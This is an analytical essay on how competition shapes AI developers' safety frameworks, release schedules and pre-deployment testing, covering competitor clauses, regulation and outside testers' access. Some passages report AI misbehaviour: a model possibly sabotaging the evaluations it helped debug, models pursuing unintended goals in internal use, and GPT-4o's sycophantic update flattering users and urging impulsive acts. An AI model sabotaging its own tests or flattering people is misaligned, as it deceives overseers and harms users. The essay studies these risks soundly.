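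All these researchers assume that competitors weigh gains against losses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) casts some doubt on that. In its experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

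The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this pattern was less consistent. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data did not support their original hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings. If executives react similarly, a rival's latest release could change their decision even when their estimates of B, L and p stay the same.

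## Framework clauses that depend on what competitors do

A rival's release can also affect a developer's decision because some safety frameworks include clauses on how to respond to competitors. These clauses vary widely in how much they permit. Useful points of comparison are what triggers a clause, who confirms the trigger, what minimum requirements remain after the developer uses the clause, and whether the developer must announce its use.

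### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is the clearest example. It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. These are the framework's two capability thresholds: a High model significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new one. OpenAI promises to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

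OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, mentions only rivals that release such a system. The clause also applies if a rival builds one without releasing it. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has built or released one, but no outsider has to agree. As with other safeguard decisions, the company's leadership decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

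OpenAI can make the adjustment only under three conditions. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The physicist Max Tegmark and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised the change, which Tegmark saw as part of a race to the bottom. The clause's conditions make it stricter than Fortune's summary suggests, but the minimum is weak because OpenAI only has to do better than the developer that triggered the clause. If that developer has almost no safeguards, the condition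 about overall risk is nearly the only real limit. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws its model.

### The baseline in every safeguard decision

Section 4.2 attracted less attention but may matter more. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough by considering the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, the group reviews rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

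This is a marginal-risk rule that applies whenever the group judges a model's safeguards. It has none of the conditions in section 4.3, so OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's or announce that the baseline affected its decision. A separate section commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context, but it may summarise or redact this. If the baseline was one consideration among several, readers might never learn how much it counted.

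A baseline set by competitors' models does not necessarily favour release. If competitors have released similar models with excellent safeguards, the comparison would make a company's weaker safeguards look worse. But evidence that the danger already exists would clearly help a company that wants to release its model.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced either section as of early December 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It still applied the April 2025 thresholds to GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, and on 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices.

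### Using the clause: an example

Suppose a rival releases a model with High cyber capability and weak safeguards, and customers begin moving to the rival. OpenAI defines High cyber capability as the ability to automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI has a similar model almost ready, with safeguards that block many requests from legitimate security researchers.

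OpenAI first has to decide whether the rival's model has High capability. It tests its own models in versions that almost never refuse, with the best tools available. It cannot get such a version of a rival's closed model, so it must infer the model's abilities from ordinary access and reported attacks. If the model performed poorly, that would set only a lower bound on its abilities, as it does for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI would also have an incentive to find more danger in the rival's model, the reverse of a developer's usual incentive, because that finding would give it more freedom with its own models.

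Next, the developer has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI's framework lists several ways to prevent misuse, including training a model to refuse, monitoring users, and restricting access to trusted people. Outsiders can test refusals in an afternoon, but they can't see how quickly the rival detects and bans attackers, so a model that refuses almost nothing might still be well monitored.

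Overall risk is harder to judge. Attackers might gain little from OpenAI's model if they can already use the rival's, but they might gain a lot if OpenAI's is cheaper or better at some part of an attack, or if the rival has banned them. OpenAI would have to predict what attackers would do, and it has no rule for how large an increase in risk is "meaningful".

Finally, OpenAI has to choose a weaker set of safeguards that is still more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI relaxes refusals but keeps strong monitoring, while the rival has moderate amounts of both, then which set is more protective depends on how much weight each safeguard deserves, and OpenAI's standard does not specify this. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" even without a rival to compare against.

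OpenAI must then acknowledge the change, but the clause sets no deadline, so the acknowledgement could appear on the day of release, leaving outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

OpenAI could also reach much the same result without using section 4.3. The Safety Advisory Group could note under section 4.2 that a similar model is already available and conclude that the lighter safeguards sufficiently minimise the remaining risk. OpenAI would not formally have lowered any requirement, so the conditions in section 4.3 would constrain it only if it chose to call its decision an adjustment.

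### If every developer had the same rule

OpenAI's rule need not produce a contradiction, even though two developers can't each be more protective than the other, because it applies only after a rival has fallen behind. Suppose outsiders could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and every developer starts at 80 and has OpenAI's rule. If all of them measure accurately, none will find a rival with weaker safeguards, so none can use the rule and it is stable.

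It stops being stable if one developer has no such rule. If that developer drops to 30, the others may drop to 31, provided each judges the extra risk small. Each might be right about its own contribution even though the combined increase is large. OpenAI's condition refers to overall risk but covers only the effect of OpenAI's own adjustment, so nobody has to add up the adjustments.

Small errors can produce a similar decline even when everyone has the rule and follows it sincerely. Suppose two developers each underrate the other's safeguards by 5 points, perhaps because each knows much more about its own monitoring than about its rival's. Developer A sees B at 75 instead of 80 and moves to 76. B then sees A at 71 and moves to 72. Each move puts the mover 4 points below the other developer, so after ten moves one of them is at 40, even though each has always believed it was the more protective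 of the two.

Real developers would not adjust so mechanically, and the public acknowledgements might alert someone long before the tenth move. The example suggests a remedy in which the same outside group measures both sets of safeguards. OpenAI's duty to share information could help, but the company decides what to share and with whom.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained a much firmer promise. The original 2023 text, quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards were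 not ready in time.

From October 2024, a footnote to the policy made an exception to the promise. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the other developer.

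Anthropic replaced the policy instead of using this exception, announcing version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Firstpost, the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible response. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. It also adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review.

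Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported in February that the company had promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A promise to match rivals is easier for everyone to keep than a promise to exceed them, because several developers can be equally careful. The promise to delay is weaker, since a company that believes it is in second place does not have to delay. If two companies made this promise and each thought the other was ahead, neither would have to delay, however dangerous their models were. It is often unclear who is ahead, especially when the strongest models are unreleased.

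Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, in which Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for.

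Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken promise. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz thought blaming competition for the change was oversimplified but not wrong, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

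The February change is good evidence that competition altered a written standard, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It is not evidence that Anthropic misread any test. After the change, outsiders could no longer know in advance that Anthropic would stop, but the company did not give up restraint altogether. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive wrote in an essay published that day that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and since February Anthropic's own policy has relied more on willingness.

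### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' frameworks take rivals' conduct into account less explicitly. How much that conduct matters depends largely on the baseline used to measure a model's contribution to harm. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, a baseline that a rival's release can't change. OpenAI's biology threshold similarly uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so OpenAI's thresholds are harder to change than its safeguards.

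In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and stated that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This competitor clause had no defined trigger, no minimum and no duty to announce its use.

Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables that scenario, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. The word "uniquely" might therefore have the same effect as a competitor clause, although Meta also promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

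xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, relies more on numerical limits. A fixed score does not move when somebody else releases a model, which makes it a good answer to the problem of shifting baselines. But xAI describes these as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is not among the eight companies for which METR found conditions for halting development.

| Developer and version | How rivals' conduct can matter | What limits this |
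|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Can justify weaker safeguards, and counts in each decision about safeguards | Public conditions for an adjustment, but none for the baseline |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | The promise to delay applies only if Anthropic thinks it is ahead | A promise to match rivals' safety efforts |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Some protections may depend on what the rest of the industry does | A weapons threshold measured against a world without generative AI |
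| Meta, 2025 | A model may not "uniquely" enable harm if a rival's already does | A promise to stop if it cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI, 2025 | Numerical limits do not move with rivals' releases | xAI keeps discretion over using them |

### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used section 4.3. Because the clause requires an acknowledgement, this is reasonable evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it. The lack of a public sign isn't evidence about section 4.2, which OpenAI may apply without an announcement.

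Anthropic's case suggests that looking only for formal uses of competitor clauses would miss the more important changes. Its policy had an exception that required it to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation, but Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. It made the change openly and gave reasons in the February announcement. But a developer can always avoid the conditions of a competitor clause by revising the framework that contains it.

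### Whether such clauses are justified

The argument for these clauses is that if attackers can already get the same help from a rival, refusing legitimate users doesn't protect anyone, and security teams lose a tool they could use to repair their systems. The careful developer also loses money and influence. Anthropic argued in February that developers in this position would lose their ability to do safety research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a similar argument that OpenAI made on 30 November, that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

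A written clause also has an advantage over an absolute promise that nobody expects a company to keep under pressure, because outsiders know beforehand what might change and have conditions to check. Without the clause, a company might find reasons why its threshold did not apply.

However, the developer that wants to proceed also decides whether a rival's conduct gives it an excuse to do so. In the OpenAI example, it judges the rival's capability and safeguards, the change in risk, and whether its own safeguards are stronger, mostly using information that outsiders don't have. Experiments on people who read evidence from one side's perspective give little reason to expect these judgments to be neutral.

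Such clauses may also make rivals more likely to relax their safeguards. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down. But if everyone knows that a developer will relax its safeguards once a rival does, its restraint gives that rival less reason to hold back. Some researchers at the companies want developers to match each other's caution instead. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that "we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A clause could commit a developer to tighten its safeguards or pause when its rivals do, so that each would lose less by stopping.

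Restraint by one company did not immediately spread to another in August 2026. OpenAI paused some training that month after finding that Astra might be Critical, while Anthropic concluded that its own most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies' models may have posed different risks. Still, OpenAI's pause is evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone, although OpenAI said it came at "great cost". Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its own pause in November. One day's share price can't show the long-term cost of waiting, but investors did not treat the pause as the disaster that arguments for competitor clauses sometimes imply.

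On balance, a competitor clause is defensible if someone outside the company confirms the trigger, a fixed minimum applies whatever rivals do, and the developer must announce that it is using the clause before release. None of the clauses above meets all three conditions. OpenAI's section 4.3 comes closest, but its conditions achieve little because section 4.2 allows the same reasoning without them.

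### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

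This limits quiet changes, but a developer can still lower its standard. If it finds a requirement too expensive, it can rewrite the requirement and explain why. If its framework contains a competitor clause, it can also use that clause as written and still comply with the framework.

California law may not cover the document that contains OpenAI's most demanding promises. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that satisfies the law, but the competitor clause is in section 4.3 of its separate Preparedness Framework. Using that clause would not by itself excuse a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no such clause. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But only the Preparedness Framework requires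 OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could weaken that rule without amending the framework that the law requires it to follow.

Anthropic similarly separates its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, from the compliance framework it publishes for California. Dropping the commitment to pause therefore mainly changed a voluntary promise, although the ban on misleading statements still covers what the company tells the public about managing catastrophic risk.

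From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's maximum per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines matter less than the publicity and the risk of lawsuits.

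The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $17 billion a quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the law. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 and must show in other ways that it complies with the law.

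All these rules depend heavily on what developers choose to write. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI proposed shared thresholds in November, but did not specify where the first one should be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. A common threshold would remove much of the need for competitor clauses if developers did not also judge their own results.

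### Checking which came first, the standard or the result

Question 1 is whether the developer wrote the standard before it knew the result. A reader can start by comparing the version of the framework in force when testing started with the version in force at release. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing old versions of its policy, with marked-up copies that show the changes. Readers need these records because Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as current in December.

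Among so many revisions, a reader should look for changes to a requirement that a model was about to fail. The 30 days allowed for explaining a change can also matter, because a developer could change a rule, release a model under it, and publish the justification afterwards.

Question 1 may have different answers for the threshold and the safeguards. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber capability well before it tested Astra, and most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so OpenAI passes on the threshold. The answer for the safeguards is less clear. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it described the necessary safeguards in the same announcement as Astra's Critical result. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but because they were published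 with the result, readers can't tell whether OpenAI based them on what the danger required or on what it could have ready in time.

A developer can write a competitor clause years in advance and still use it to change a requirement after a bad result. The date of the rival's release helps show why the requirement changed. If a developer adjusts its safeguards soon after a rival's model appears, and before testing its own, the rival's conduct is a plausible reason. If the rival's model has been available for six months and the developer mentions it only after its own model fails a test, the failure is the more likely reason. Timing also matters when a developer counts rivals' models as part of the existing risk, and the developer should be able to show that it chose which models to count before it saw how its own compared.

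## Whether the release schedule leaves time for a bad result

A developer can write its standard early, test its model honestly and still be unable to act on what it finds because the launch is only days away. How often this happens depends partly on how frequently the developer releases new models and partly on whether anyone is willing to move a launch date.

### From finished model to launch

Automated tests usually come first because they are quick. Red-teaming and trials with human participants take longer, and analysing the results and reaching a decision also take time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, three specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a separate team criticised it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework then decided which safeguards the model needed.

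After a bad result, the developer has to repair the model or its safeguards, for example by training the model further or adding a filter, and then test again, because a repair can fail or cause a new problem.

Suppose a developer has 21 days between finishing a model and launching it:

| Step | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Days 1–3 | Days 1–3 |
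| Tests by experts and outsiders | Days 4–12 | Days 4–12 |
| Analysis | Days 13–15 | Days 13–15 |
| Repair | – | Days 16–24 |
| Retest | – | Days 25–29 |
| Outcome | Six days left for a decision | Eight days late |

The developer can act on a bad result on day 15 only if it can move the launch date. If it can't, it has to launch with the fault or persuade itself that the fault doesn't matter. A quick remedy, such as limiting the model to approved customers, might fit into the last six days, but it would disappoint everyone else who was expecting the model.

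The repair and retest take 14 days, so the developer must find the problem by the end of day 7 to launch on time. That leaves time to fix anything the automated tests found, but very little of what the experts found. A tight schedule therefore leaves the least time to act on tests that depend on human judgement, which often find problems the automated tests missed.

Those numbers are invented, but six days is realistic. When METR tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, it received the first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI launched the model six days later, on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled by the Substack writer miclchen. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, although most quote the developers' or testers' own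 documents.

### How often new models appear

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently released major models every two or three months. The dates in the table come from company announcements and system cards, except those for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Developer | From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 days |
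| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 69 days, with Claude Opus 5.5 in between |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 266 days, with at least GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, available by 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May 2026 | At least 103 days, not counting any versions in between |

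OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.2 to Astra were 89 days apart on average, if GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the only models counted in between. Including other versions would shorten the average.

The pace of releases has varied. In August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said releases were clearly slowing and blamed politics, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI together released three major models within about four weeks.

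A short interval between releases leaves a developer less room for delay, though it does not prove that testing was rushed, because a company can develop and test several models at once. In the example, a schedule that allows for one repair takes 29 days, or 42% of the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. An eight-day delay would take away more than a tenth of a model's time as the company's newest product.

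Frequent releases also make it tempting to leave a fault until the next version. That can be sensible if the fault is minor and the next version does fix it. But it also risks approving a new model before anyone has learned from the last one, much as Challenger's readiness review was held before anyone had learned from the previous shuttle flight.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025, and that one called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness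 Framework.

Most access periods that developers or testers have disclosed since then fall between a few days and three weeks:

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
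| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

All but the last of these figures come from miclchen's list. They don't show a steady decline after the Financial Times story, and developers often don't disclose the testing time. But every period is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. A developer's own staff may test for much longer than outsiders do, so these shorter periods don't mean that anyone broke the code.

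A short testing period can also leave a developer with no result to consider. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days after the first. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one. Apollo's testing therefore could not have stopped the launch, however dangerous the model was, though other tests might have.

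A longer evaluation would not solve every problem. To assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its ten days of access for a few additional tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An outside evaluator in this position can check the company's reasoning, but its conclusion still depends heavily on the company's own measurements.

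### Debugging the tests in a hurry

Time pressure can affect the quality of the tests as well as their number. The Opus 4.6 system card, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", disclosed that Anthropic staff used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and "fix issues under time pressure". The company recognised that a model with harmful goals could interfere with the tests meant to detect those goals.

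Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considered such goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and it had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come from tests that the model helped to repair, but Anthropic also drew on outside testers and on methods for examining a model's internal workings.

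Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem than sabotage. Anthropic warned that teams working to compressed timelines might "accept code changes they don't fully understand". Someone would notice a change that made a test crash, but a change that made the test miss harmful answers would produce a low, plausible score that a team in a hurry would have little reason to question. The passage is first-hand evidence that time pressure reached the testing, but it doesn't show that any result was wrong.

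### Whether testing can keep up

In April 2025, OpenAI said that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence". It said experts would continue their "deep dives" to make sure the tests measured the right things.

This is a good answer for tests that software can run. A developer can run the same tests on every version overnight, and no steps get skipped because someone is tired. But automation does much less to shorten trials with human participants, arguments over what a score means, or repairs. In the example, cutting the automated tests from three days to one would still leave the developer six days late after a bad result. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes OpenAI's former safety lead, who wanted releases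 to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Some of that planning takes time because people have to settle disagreements.

Another reply is that frequent updates are small, so each carries less new risk than a rare, large release, and developers can correct mistakes sooner. Both points are reasonable, provided reviewers look at the total change. If they compare each model only with the one before, ten improvements of 5% could each look minor while compounding to 63%.

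Updates may also be getting larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. If that is right, 69 days now bring about as much progress as 138 days used to. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falling to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Even at 1.4 times, a developer that keeps the same interval between releases has more change to assess before each one.

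Testing earlier versions is probably the most useful of these responses, because it can reveal a problem before training ends. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some without training to refuse harmful requests. It used the highest score from any snapshot in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, so an ability seen in an earlier snapshot is less likely to be missed because the final one happened to score low.

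Early tests can't replace the final ones. Anthropic found that some snapshots were stronger in biology or chemistry and others in cyberattacks or autonomy, so a model can gain a dangerous ability late in training. Safeguards may also be unfinished when outsiders first see a model. A developer that tests early still needs a few days at the end to repeat the most important tests, and a plan for bad results.

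### Staff use the model first

Employees often start using a model long before its public launch, so the deadline that matters may be earlier than this section has assumed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use could lead to unacceptable misuse, or to harm from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Even storing a powerful model creates a risk that someone will steal it.

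The first version of Claude Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026 and was still not open to the general public four months later, according to the AI Futures Notes blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. A bad test result in June could have changed the public launch, but Anthropic would already have been using the model internally for four months.

METR's assessment of Anthropic includes scores for internal models on an index that combines many capability tests. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates from a METR chart of those scores that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points between late February and late September 2026. Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its own similar index. The two scales may not match exactly, but the gap is clearly more than a minor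 update.

Brinton's figure may understate the gap, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and smaller teams may have had access earlier. The gap also affects how outsiders judge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

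Internal use can help with testing because staff may notice faults that no test was designed to find. Anthropic used evidence from internal trials in its assessment of Opus 4.6. Employees are fewer than the public and better known to the company, so they are less likely to include someone planning a biological attack. But they may give a model access to the company's code, computers and research, which an ordinary customer can't do.

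Safeguards can also be weaker inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have told a reporter that they fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If they are right, cancelling a launch protects the public from direct misuse but leaves the model running inside the company, where it may help to build its successor.

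AI Futures Notes argues that delaying only the public release could therefore increase the overall danger, partly because outsiders would have less warning of what AI can do. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow. He argues that preparing a model for customers takes work that could go into research, and that the leading company may care more about reaching superintelligence first than about selling its current model. Companies could then have less reason to release a model early and more reason to start using it internally early.

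### Finding out whether the date could have moved

Question 6, whether a bad result could have changed the date, therefore has to be asked separately about the public launch and the start of internal use. A developer could have a flexible launch date and still let staff use a model before anyone had tested it properly.

Past delays are useful evidence, depending on their cause. OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its plans can change, and Mythos shows that Anthropic can hold a model back from the public for months. But a delay caused by a government's objection or overloaded computers is little evidence of whether a company would wait because of its own safety tests.

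A long run of punctual launches would be a reason for concern. Suppose one model in five has a fault that takes longer to repair than the schedule allows. The chance that ten models in a row have no such fault, and so can all launch on time, is about 11%. Outsiders can rarely make this calculation for a real company because developers often announce a model only on the day they release it, without disclosing any earlier dates they missed.

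An outsider would need these records to answer the question properly:

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| When the developer set the launch date, and each later change with its reason | Whether safety results had ever moved a date |
| When each test ended and its result reached the people deciding | Whether they had time to act on it |
| Promises to customers, cloud companies and investors | What a delay would have cost |
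| Notes of the decision, including any proposal to wait | Whether delay was a real option |
| When staff first used the model, and for what | Which tests came too late for internal use |

System cards sometimes include the dates of outside tests. If testers delivered their findings two days before launch, the developer probably could not have completed a long repair without delaying the release. Most other records are internal, and the public may not see them even if the company shows them to outside reviewers. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research but reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A launch calendar from a past release should be less sensitive, since it need not contain anything about how to build a model.

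The order of events in the release schedule matters most. A developer that sets the release date only after it has the safety results can act on them much more easily, although its staff may already have a date in mind if a rival has just released a model.

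## Models released on unclear evidence

Few internal records of release decisions become public, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about three decisions for outsiders to apply the six questions to them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had made some of its testers uneasy, and withdrew it within days. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its junior researchers. In August 2026 it concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Both of Anthropic's conclusions were probably right, but outside reviewers found the reasons for them inadequate.

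### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model's responses were sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing people. They flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

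OpenAI explained the decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

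Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the model on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to it in sessions they called "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured it.

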